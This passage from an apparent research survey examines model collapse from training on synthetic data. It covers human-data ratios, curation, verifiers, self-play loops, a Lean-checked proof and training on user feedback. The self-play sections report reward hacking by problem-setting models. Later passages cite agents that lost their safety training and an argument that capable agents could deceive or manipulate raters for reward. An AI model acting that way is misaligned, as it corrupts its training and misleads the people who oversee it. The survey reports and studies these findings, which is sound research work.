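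In real models, both the number of original examples and their share of the training data matter. Kazdan and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on different mixtures of original and synthetic replies to instructions. The number of original examples explained 59% of the variation in error and their share explained 34%, in separate calculations. With 1,024 or fewer original examples, adding about a thousand synthetic ones improved the model. With more than that, adding synthetic examples almost always made it worse, and training on original examples alone could work better than training on a mixture with ten times as many original examples. A developer with more than 1,024 original examples would gain more by deleting synthetic data than by paying for new human data.

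### Very large ratios

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, reach much higher figures, partly because they study a different cause of decline. The coin has only chance error, which pushes the estimate up as often as down. Marchi and colleagues let both human and synthetic data accumulate indefinitely, so that chance error averages out, and look at the distortion from a sampling temperature other than 1. If there are $\mu$ human items for every synthetic one, the model settles where

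$$\theta_e = \frac{\tau(\theta_e)+\mu\,\theta_0}{1+\mu}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ contains the frequencies in the human data, $\theta_e$ contains the model's final frequencies, and $\tau$ is the effect of temperature. The final model is therefore a weighted average of the human data and its own distorted output.

In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 cut a word that people use 20% of the time to 0.4% in two generations without human data. By the formula above, one human item for every four synthetic ones keeps the word at about 4%. Equal amounts keep it at 11%, and eight human items for each synthetic one keep it at 18%. No ratio brings it back to 20%. There is no sharp threshold between safety and collapse, so how much human data is enough depends on how much distortion the developer will accept.

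Marchi and colleagues prove that above a certain ratio the model comes close to $\theta_e$ from any starting point. They measure closeness with the Fisher-Rao distance, which is sensitive to differences in rare outcomes. Earlier work used ordinary straight-line distance, which becomes uninformative when there are many possible outcomes. For example, if two models each spread their probability evenly over 5,000 words and had no words in common, the straight-line distance between them would be only 0.02, while their Fisher-Rao distance would be the largest possible.

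For the stricter guarantee, the theorem requires more than $2n^2$ human items per synthetic one when there are $n$ equally likely outcomes, the temperature is 1 and training is perfect. That is more than 8 for a coin, 72 for a die and 5 billion for a choice among 50,000 tokens.

These figures are far higher than such a model needs. At a temperature of 1, $\tau$ has no effect and the equation gives $\theta_e=\theta_0$ for any positive $\mu$, so even a little human data would eventually bring the model to exactly the right frequencies. The theorem gives an amount of human data that is sufficient, but the proof doesn't show that less would fail. Marchi and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, but their proof supports only the narrower claim that the earlier guarantee was weaker than it looked.

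*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that, for a simple statistical model of language, training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse. For this simple case, it also shows that a developer who adds original data must still limit the amount of synthetic data to keep the model close to its starting point.

### Rare words

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the effect of different fresh fractions directly. The paper borrows from the study of cultural evolution, which distinguishes two ways in which copying loses knowledge: a copy may be imperfect, or it may be a faithful copy of something that is no longer true. One equation covers both. Let $q_t$ be the share of some kind of knowledge, such as rare words or facts about footbridges, that generation $t$ has right. Then

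$$q_{t+1} = \phi + (1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t,$$

where $\phi$ is the chance that the fresh data supplies an item, $\sigma$ the chance that synthetic text passes it on intact, and $u$ the chance that it has changed in the meantime. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with variance.) The share stops changing at

$$q^* = \frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}.$$

Suppose fresh text covers 40% of a region's footbridges in each generation, synthetic text passes on 80% of what the last model knew, and no bridge ever opens or closes. Then $q^* = 0.4/(1-0.6\times0.8)$, or 77%. If a tenth of the bridges change in each generation, $q^*$ falls to 70%, and by a companion formula the model gives outdated answers for about another 6% of the bridges. With the same rate of change, even perfect copying would raise $q^*$ only to 87%. Without fresh data, $q^*$ is zero unless copying is perfect and nothing changes.

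The fraction $\phi$ is larger than the fresh fraction because a small sample of text contains more than its share of the vocabulary. When Le used Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as the human source, the fresh text alone supplied 15% of the usual number of rare words when it made up 10% of the training set, and 60% when it made up half.

For the main experiment, Le trained simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The first generation learned from 30,000 tokens of Darwin's book or of *Moby-Dick*, and each of the 12 later generations learned from a mixture of the previous model's output and sentences drawn again from the book. Le repeated the test for 10 generations on Wikipedia text with OPT-125m, the small language model that Shumailov and colleagues had used. The table shows the share of rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) that remained in the training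 text at the end, relative to the start.

| Fresh fraction | Darwin | *Moby-Dick* | OPT-125m, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 18% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

The first 10% of fresh data has the largest effect, and each further increase adds less. For the two books, Le could predict every result to within three percentage points from word frequencies alone, without fitting anything. So in these simple models, rare words disappear only by chance, and fresh text restores them.

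Le also tried accumulation on the books. Accumulation deletes no data, so every rare word survived, but perplexity on human text still rose by 30% to 40%. With half the data fresh, perplexity rose by 20% to 30%. Measuring which words survive can therefore miss a decline in how well the model uses them.

Without fresh data, OPT-125m kept 59% of rare words, while the frequency calculation predicts 33%. Le's explanation is that every generation started again from Meta's original trained weights, which brought in vocabulary from a much larger body of human text each time. Unlike Shumailov and colleagues, Le did not prompt the model with human text, so the prompts added no human words. Perplexity rose from 47 to 102 with no fresh data, and levelled off at 68, 56 and 52 with 10%, 30% and 50% fresh data.

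In these tests, "fresh" only meant that the sentences were drawn again from the same book or the same Wikipedia collection, and some of them had appeared in earlier rounds. Drawing again from an unchanging source is easier than providing new information about a changing world.

### Facts that change

In one of Le's next tests with the word-prediction models, the human text came from a window that slid through the two books, so new vocabulary kept arriving. When the whole window changed each generation, the share of fresh human text needed to keep 80% of the current rare words rose from about 30% to about 45%. The copied text lacked the new words, but none of it had become false.

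To study falsehood, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. The human text always gave each person's current city, but mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. Between generations, each person moved with a set probability. Le then trained OPT-125m for 10 generations on a mixture of current human text and the previous model's output. In some runs, each generation started from the original weights, and in others, from the previous model's weights. The table shows the share of correct answers with 30% fresh data, with the share of outdated answers in brackets. For comparison, it also shows the share of correct answers from models trained only on current human text.

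| Chance of moving | Restarted | Inherited | All fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

When nobody moves, inheriting weights helps a great deal and even beats training on fresh text alone, because each model adds what it learns from its training text to what earlier models learned. When people move often, the inherited models retain outdated information about where they live. At the highest rate of moving, these models output a former city for about one person in five, and training on fresh text alone produced nearly twice as many correct answers.

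Le measured $\phi$ and $\sigma$ in the world where nobody moves and used them to predict results in the other worlds. For people with a moderate number of mentions, the predictions for restarted models were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for correct answers and 1.5 for outdated ones. The equation does not describe the inherited models well, because a network's memory is not copied with fixed accuracy, as a text might be. Inheriting weights is also not always an advantage when little changes. On abstracts of research papers written after OPT's original training, models with inherited weights became worse at predicting rare words than restarted ones.

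This experiment exposes a gap in the case for accumulation, because the theorems supporting it assume that the truth stays the same. If ten generations of archived pages describe the bridge at Tarn Mill as open and this year's notices describe it as shut, the archive preserves the old answer, and its pages outnumber the new notices. Le's models are tiny, and real facts don't come in fixed sentence patterns or change at uniform rates, so the percentages won't carry over to commercial systems. The distinction between lost and outdated knowledge should still apply to them, because it doesn't depend on model size. The experiments also assume a supply of fresh text, which Le goes on to question.

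### Whether more data still helps

Developers have a further reason to worry about synthetic data. A model's error normally falls in a predictable way as its training set grows, and a mixture might lose that benefit even if nothing resembling collapse occurs. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied this in a single round of linear regression. A share $p$ of the examples is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. As the dataset grows relative to the number of parameters, the ordinary error shrinks toward zero, but another term remains:

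$$\zeta \approx p^2 \times \text{mismatch},$$

where the mismatch is the average squared difference between the wrong rule and the right one. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, because any fixed share of synthetic data, even 1%, eventually stops further data from helping. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem unless their influence shrinks to nothing.

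"Collapse" may be too strong a word when little of the data is synthetic. With 1% synthetic data, the remaining error is a ten-thousandth of the mismatch. If the mismatch is as large as the random variation in the data, the ordinary error takes about 10,000 examples per parameter to fall to that level. But with half the data synthetic, the remaining error is a quarter of the mismatch, and a developer would notice it after about four examples per parameter.

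The result also assumes the mismatch stays fixed as the dataset grows. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regressions, a larger first dataset makes the first program more accurate, which brings its synthetic data closer to the truth. This difference is one reason two analyses of linear regression can reach such different conclusions. The training procedure also matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same floor when a standard step-by-step training method uses mixed data, but proves that a simple two-stage procedure avoids it.

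The best test on actual language models comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text consisted of web pages that a model had rewritten, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The rest consisted of textbook chapters that a model had composed from keywords or outlines. They then fitted the error to the formula

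$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. If the regression theory carried over directly, adding synthetic text would raise $E$.

Every mixture tested had a lower estimated $E$ than web pages alone, and the lowest was for one-third encyclopedia-style rewrites and two-thirds web pages. With large training sets, models trained on one-third rewritten text reached a given error five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on rewritten text did not give this speedup. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30%.

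Textbook chapters were less useful. Alone, they produced clearly worse models than web pages did. A one-third share of chapters began to help after about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share did not, and for small models and datasets the best share was often below 5%. Kang and colleagues leave the cause open, but outside information could explain the difference. A rewritten council notice still contains the council's facts, whereas a chapter composed from a keyword contains only what the generating model had already learned. An 8-billion-parameter model also produced better rewrites than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one, as one would expect if most of the useful information came from the documents.

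These results are compatible with the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, which assumes that the human data matches the test data exactly. Kang and colleagues started with unfiltered web pages and tested their models on Wikipedia and a varied collection of other text. Their human data therefore didn't match the test data exactly, and rewriting it may have reduced the mismatch by removing clutter. A developer who already had clean, well-chosen human text might gain less. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained models on different proportions of synthetic data and found that performance tended to fall as the synthetic share rose. This also suggests that the kind of data matters more than any universal ratio.

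Commercial practice is close to the range that Kang and colleagues recommend. About 40% of Arcee's training mix for Trinity Large was synthetic text, mostly rephrased web pages. But Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well, and the largest model they tested was far smaller than current commercial models. They judged success by average error, which is a poor measure of performance on rare facts. They also trained only one generation of models, so they didn't test what happens when the model that rephrases web pages was itself trained on rephrased pages.

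## Selecting and testing machine-made data: curators, verifiers and environments

Outside information can enter a training loop even when nobody writes anything new. A person may keep one of a model's outputs and discard the rest, a program may test an answer, or a game may end in a win or a loss. How much a model can learn this way depends on what the person, test or game can distinguish.

### When people pick the best output

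The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of one. The training dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when each new model trains on such choices from the one before. They extend the usual formula for a choice between two replies to $K$ candidates, so that a person picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

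$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\cdots+e^{r(x_K)}},$$

where $r$ measures how much people like an output. Call $e^{r}$ its appeal. If people choose among very many candidates, and the next model learns the resulting frequencies perfectly, each output's share changes by a simple rule:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average appeal in round } t}.$$

Suppose a model writes three kinds of description of the walk past Tarn Mill. In the original human text, 10% are glowing, 30% are plain and 60% dwell on the mud, and their appeals are 4, 2 and 1. The average appeal is $0.1\times4+0.3\times2+0.6\times1=1.6$, so after one round the glowing share is $10\%\times4/1.6=25\%$. The table shows the rounded percentages of glowing, plain and muddy descriptions when models train only on people's picks and when half of the training data is the original human text.

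| Round | Picks only | Half picks, half human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 30 / 60 | 10 / 30 / 60 |
| 1 | 25 / 38 / 38 | 18 / 34 / 49 |
| 2 | 47 / 35 / 18 | 24 / 33 / 43 |
| 3 | 68 / 26 / 6 | 28 / 31 / 41 |
| 5 | 91 / 9 / 1 | 33 / 28 / 39 |
| 10 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 35 / 26 / 38 |

With picks only, the plain descriptions gain at first because their appeal is above average, then lose once the average passes 2. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in general, the average appeal rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance in appeal. The average approaches the highest appeal among the original outputs, and the variance goes to zero. Outputs that tie for the highest appeal all survive, in their original proportions to one another, and only the outputs that people like less disappear.

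Offering fewer candidates slows this down, because with $K$ candidates an output's share can grow at most $K$-fold in a round. If people choose between two descriptions at a time, the share of glowing descriptions after three rounds is 28% instead of 68%.

As the number of candidates grows, the effect of $t$ rounds of picking approaches that of one run of preference training in which the penalty for departing from the original model has weight $1/t$. So people who publish only the outputs they like are unintentionally doing preference training on future models, and the penalty gets weaker every round.

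Human text stops the drift but doesn't restore the human proportions. In the example, the glowing share levels off at 35%, more than three times its share in the human text. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the drift is limited when there are fewer than $1/(K-1)$ picked items for each human one. For Midjourney's four candidates ($K = 4$), this condition requires more than three-quarters of the data to be human. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example levels off without meeting it.

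They also ran the loop on small photographs in ten classes, such as planes and cats, with an image classifier in place of the people. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the classifier scored pictures by how likely they were to be planes, the generator ended up producing almost only planes. In a second test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in two real photographs for every generated one kept the classes roughly equal while the average score still rose.

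People's choices add information, but mostly about what they like. If the glowing descriptions all wrongly say that the footbridge is open, that claim spreads from 10% of the text to all of it, unless some of the people choosing have been to the bridge and care about the error. The outcome also depends on who chooses. Ferbach and colleagues note that, according to its documentation, one collection of image ratings came mostly from people in Western, educated, rich countries. A competitor could also choose badly on purpose, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against this.

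### Testing for correctness

A verifier asks whether an output is right, whatever its appeal. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a verifier has to be. Suppose a poor model sorts walkers' reviews into favourable and unfavourable and gets 60% of them wrong. A verifier keeps 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones survive, so the right answers are now in the majority. In general, if the verifier keeps a share $\phi$ of the right answers and $\psi$ of the wrong ones, right answers outnumber wrong ones as long as the model's error rate is below

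$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

In this example the threshold is 75%, compared with 50% with no filter and 100% with a perfect one. Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and two classes, a new model trained on the surviving answers matches the best possible classifier if the error rate is below the threshold. Above it, the new model learns to give the opposite of that classifier's answers. The theorem concerns classifiers that learn one general rule, so right answers on some examples cancel out errors on others. A fact about a single footbridge does not follow from such a rule, so right answers about other things cannot correct a false one that passes the verifier.

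Their experiments show why selection can add so much. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first-choice answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it generated 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled, and a verifier that let through about half of the wrong answers was enough for the new model to match the one that generated its data.

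A better model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, a version of Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. When Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, chose which of Llama 2's to keep, the result was about the same as choosing at random. Llama 2 did better at selecting its own, partly because it could choose among articles outside its training set, which were new human text. The best selector compared each summary with one that a professional had written. Training on the closest 12.5% produced a better model than training on every human summary in the dataset, but this method still needed the human summaries as its standard of comparison.

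### The verifier's own errors

If training and verification continue for many rounds, the verifier's mistakes start to matter more than the model's. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this in linear regression. Their verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to what the verifier's own estimate $\theta_c$ would predict. With ever more accepted data in each round, the model's own estimate approaches $\theta_c$. If $D_k$ is the expected squared distance between the two estimates after $k$ rounds, then apart from random error it shrinks by a constant factor each time:

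$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{random error}, \qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

Suppose a walk really takes 60 minutes, a model's first estimate is 57, and the verifier's is 62. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model's estimates run 57, 59.5, 60.75, 61.4 and so on toward 62. The error falls from 3 minutes to half a minute in the first round, then grows toward 2 minutes. A developer who looked only at the first round would conclude that the method works. A stricter verifier only moves the estimates toward 62 faster. They approach the true value only if the verifier has no bias, and a large bias can leave the model less accurate than when it started.

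*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports the same rise and fall when developers filter synthetic data with a reward model and use the same amount in every round. Using more data in later rounds gave a smoother, mostly upward path. This fits the theorem, in which the random error disappears only if the amount of data keeps growing.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own best output, as chosen by a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures. On a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), the generator reached 21.2, while one trained directly on all 60,000 pictures scored 17.6. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed. The generator improved because the verifier passed on information from the 60,000 pictures, though some was lost. A verifier of this kind passes on human data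 collected earlier, so it can't provide information about anything that has changed since.

### Filters that keep typical text

Developers often can't test whether text is true, so they may filter for text that looks normal. A common method is to keep the samples that a model rates most probable. In the experiments with OPT-125m, Le had the model generate twice as much text as needed and kept the more probable half. After ten generations, only 5% of the rare words remained, and the number of distinct three-word sequences per thousand words had fallen from 940 to 267. When Le kept a random half instead, 57% of the rare words remained, about the same as with no filter.

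Probability measures how closely a sentence resembles text the model already produces. A sentence about a chain across the steps at Tarn Mill is less probable than one about a scenic riverside stroll, so the filter removes the one with news in it. In simple word-prediction models trained on Darwin and *Moby-Dick*, filtering by the model's own probabilities was no worse than choosing at random, but filtering by a second model trained on human text, or by overlap with human phrases, removed nearly every rare word. A filter that favoured rare words kept about half of them, but it also kept the errors around them, and the models then predicted human text worse than with no filter.

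Llama 2 improved when it kept the summaries it rated most probable, which seems to contradict this. But Feng and colleagues ran a single round and measured the overlap with human summaries, while Le ran ten rounds and counted rare words. Keeping easy, typical examples may well raise an average score after one round and still do great damage when every generation repeats it.

Le compares filters to how people learn from each other. Some people copy what is common, some copy whoever is most successful, and some copy and then check against the world. The comparison predicts that a filter's effect depends on the source of the information behind its criterion, and hardly at all on how much it discards. Le tested only filters of the first kind, so the evidence for the other two comes from work such as Ferbach's and Feng's.

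### Learning by playing against oneself

An environment goes further than a verifier because the model can act in it and see what happens. The first great success was in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games of Go. Its successor AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. It played against itself, searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would have picked, and trained the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner. It beat the strongest existing programs in all three games. The program could use the rules to score every game exactly, without human judges, and its opponent was always as strong as it was, so the games got harder as it improved.

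Language has no such rules. One early adaptation, SPIN, trains a model to distinguish human replies from those of its own previous version. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), SPIN provably converges to the distribution of the human data, so it can match that data but not surpass it. The survey also reports that when language models talk to each other for many turns, their conversations drift toward the same few end states, whatever the starting topic.

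Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, found a substitute for the rules of a game in the programming language Python. One model both sets and solves the problems. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output each time. The model must then predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answers. As a setter of problems, the model earns

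$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds,}\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it always solves earns nothing.

This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests. The model then slightly outperformed similar models trained on thousands of problems chosen by people. The average across both kinds of test rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one.

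"Zero" in the name refers to the practice problems, and the models had already been pretrained on human text. That pretraining affected the results a good deal. The version with extra pretraining on code started with lower mathematics scores than the general version but finished with higher ones, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points.

### Where self-play stalls

Python can't check a mathematics problem written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no checker and starts with two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one, on the theory that such questions are neither too easy nor too hard. Huang and colleagues reported that a model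 with 8 billion parameters gained 3.8 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

The gains did not last. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten. They sampled the questions and found that 76.5% made sense in round one but only 39.5% in round five. The rest lacked a condition or contradicted themselves, like a question about a walker's arrival time that doesn't give the distance. The solver's answers to such questions disagree, and R-Zero treats disagreement as a sign of useful difficulty. Its filter therefore made the problem worse, and only 27.6% of the questions it kept in round five were valid.

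To test whether bad questions caused the decline, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. In one set 507 questions were invalid, and in the other a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had repaired them. The model scored 49.9 after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the original. The questions were also repetitive. By round five, three types of question made up 59.5% of the training data, and R-Zero's repetition penalty missed this because it compared only wording, which varied. The solver's answers also got worse, and by round ten its most common answer to each valid question was right only 2% of the time.

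The paper's own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each new question with eight others and rejects repeats. R-Quest scored above R-Zero's best result in all ten rounds and reached 51.9 in the last. Removing the training on invalid questions eventually made it collapse, and removing the check on repeats led to a slower decline. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, labelled the valid and invalid questions at the start. R-Quest needs no further help from a stronger model, but it keeps training on the information GPT-5.6 Sol supplied, because those examples make up a tenth of each round's training data.

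*Survive or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes the gate, which decides what enters a self-play system's training set, from the reward. Without the gate, self-play collapsed irreversibly under every reward tested. Rewarding agreement among the solver's own answers was especially harmful. Once the solver had settled on a wrong answer, its answers agreed most easily on ambiguous problems, so corrupted problems earned higher rewards than sound ones. This is reward hacking, in which a model gains a high training score in a way its designers did not intend. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites other work that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to reward hacking by the model that sets the problems.

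Not every system stalls early. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on visual problems they create themselves, was still improving after five rounds, from 50.7% to 56.6%. R-Zero, by contrast, peaked in its third round, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline in MM-Zero. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a system for agents that search for information, made most of its gains in about the first 50 training steps, and results after the second round depended on the size of the model. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model that locates things in satellite images levelled off by the sixth round on a fixed set of queries but improved again when the researchers kept doubling the set, which suggests that the supply of new material had been limiting it.

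Human examples can also provide that supply. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses R-Zero's loop but shows the questioner a few human-written problems each time and mixes others into the solver's training.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used up or will soon use up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science. They added that imitating people can't produce knowledge that no person has yet. In their view, data that an agent generates by acting in an environment avoids both limits, because it grows with use and gets harder as the agent improves. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about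 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also object that people usually reward an AI's output without seeing its consequences. A rater who gives a cake recipe a high mark after only reading it is guessing how the cake would turn out. They would rather base rewards on actual results, such as reports from people who baked and ate the cake, or measurements of heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. People would still choose which measurements matter, and that choice could change over time depending on how satisfied they were.

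Much of this agrees with the evidence on closed loops. A measurement brings in outside information, and it changes when the world does, unlike a judge model trained on old data. An agent that could look at a camera on the Tarn Mill footbridge wouldn't need a walker to tell it about the chain.

One reply is that experience has so far built on human data without replacing it. AlphaProof had its 100,000 proofs, and Absolute Zero had a pretrained model. Another is that training against a checker mainly sharpens reasoning that the original model could already produce with some luck, according to a 2025 finding cited in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. This must be true of a single round of selection, since a filter can only shift weight among existing outputs. It is less of a limit over many rounds, because raising the chance of a rare good step makes longer chains of such steps possible,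 and a search can combine them. AlphaZero reached superhuman play from random moves this way. The finding fairly describes many small experiments, but it can't be a general limit, because by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no person had been able to prove.

A reward connected to the world can still leave out some of what people want. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites work in which an isolated group of self-improving agents gradually lost its safety training, and Zhao and colleagues saw a Llama model produce some worrying reasoning while it trained only on Python puzzles. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton that their proposal does not solve the alignment problem, because a capable agent could raise a reward based on people's feedback by deceiving or manipulating them.

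### What a proof checker can ground

The clearest case of a machine-made result with a reliable check is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November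 2026) with his own computer checks, which also covered a later 76,000-line version.

Because Lean has checked every step, people can accept the proof as valid without trusting Claude or reading all those lines. Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how persuasive it is, how typical it looks or how many models agree with it, the properties that caused errors in the other filters. A model trained on proofs that Lean had accepted would be learning from correct proofs, no matter how many generations of models had written them.

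In one sense the checker adds no new facts, because the axioms already determine the answer. But a model can't compute everything that follows from what it has learned, just as the small eigenvalue model couldn't identify its own best answers. Lean's check of a particular proof therefore still gives the model new information.

People contributed much that the checker couldn't. Bernhard Riemann asked the question, and later mathematicians judged it important and built the theory around it. People also developed Lean and its library of definitions. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone who understands the subject has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If a definition were subtly wrong, Lean would accept a valid proof of a different statement. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in words that the writer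 Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A proof can also pass Lean's check without giving any mathematician a better understanding of prime numbers.

### Questions without a checker

Checks like Lean's exist for formal mathematics and, less completely, for programs, because a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include. For most of what people ask a chatbot, checks are weaker or missing.

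Whether the Tarn Mill bridge is open has a definite answer, but checking it requires a visit, which no amount of computing can replace, and the answer goes out of date. Whether a flood or years of neglect damaged the bridge also has a true answer, but people may dispute it. The evidence may be incomplete, and the people best placed to judge it may have something to gain from one answer. A verifier trained on one side's reports would steadily draw the model toward that side while its scores improved, like the biased verifier in Yi and colleagues' regression.

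Taste is different, because a verifier has nothing to measure beyond people's judgments. If walkers prefer the glowing description, their choices are the best evidence of that preference. But a training loop turns the preference into output that is almost all glowing. A reader who likes the glowing description best may still not want every description to be like that, and the minority who would rather read about the mud get nothing they want. Yi and colleagues point out that a single score for the quality of an image or an open-ended text is bound to be subjective, and that natural language may have no single true model for training to approach.

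Whether the council should spend its money on the bridge or on a school bus is a question of values. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about it, so whoever built a verifier for it would have to choose which answer to count as correct. Developers mostly handle such questions with written principles and people's ratings, including ratings from users of deployed models.

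## Training on live conversations and user feedback

The walker who found a chain across the steps at Tarn Mill might tell the chatbot, "No, it's still shut." Before that message can affect a later model, software has to find it among millions of others, interpret it and use it to change the model's parameters. The developer also needs permission to use it. For instance, people whose settings prevent OpenAI from training on their ChatGPT conversations can't influence later models this way.

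### From a complaint to a changed model

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, carried out all these steps on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose messages they had sorted. Users retried a request with feedback in 26.5% of the messages, made a new request in 40.4%, opened a conversation in 27.1% and repeated a request without adding anything in 4.8%. Feedback was concentrated in long conversations, where 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn were retries with feedback. A message such as "Could you provide more details?" also counts as feedback, though it contains no new information about the world.

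In their first method, user-guided rewrites, a model revises its reply in response to the user's complaint. A reward model scores both versions, and software discards the rewrite if it scores lower than the original. Training then uses the surviving pairs, along with a short summary of what each user's past conversations suggest about their preferences. For a request $x$, a user summary $p$, a rewrite $y^+$ and an original reply $y^-$, the penalty is

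$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ is a setting, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite ("The bridge is still shut") and halves that of the original ("The bridge is open"), the penalty falls to 0.22 when $\beta$ is 1. If the rewrite reflects a misreading of the complaint and the reward model fails to detect it, training favours the misreading.

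The second method handles requests that users didn't follow up on. The model writes 64 replies, a reward model scores them using the user summary, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair. This can produce a reply closer to the walker's taste, but neither the request nor the summary contains information about the state of the bridge.

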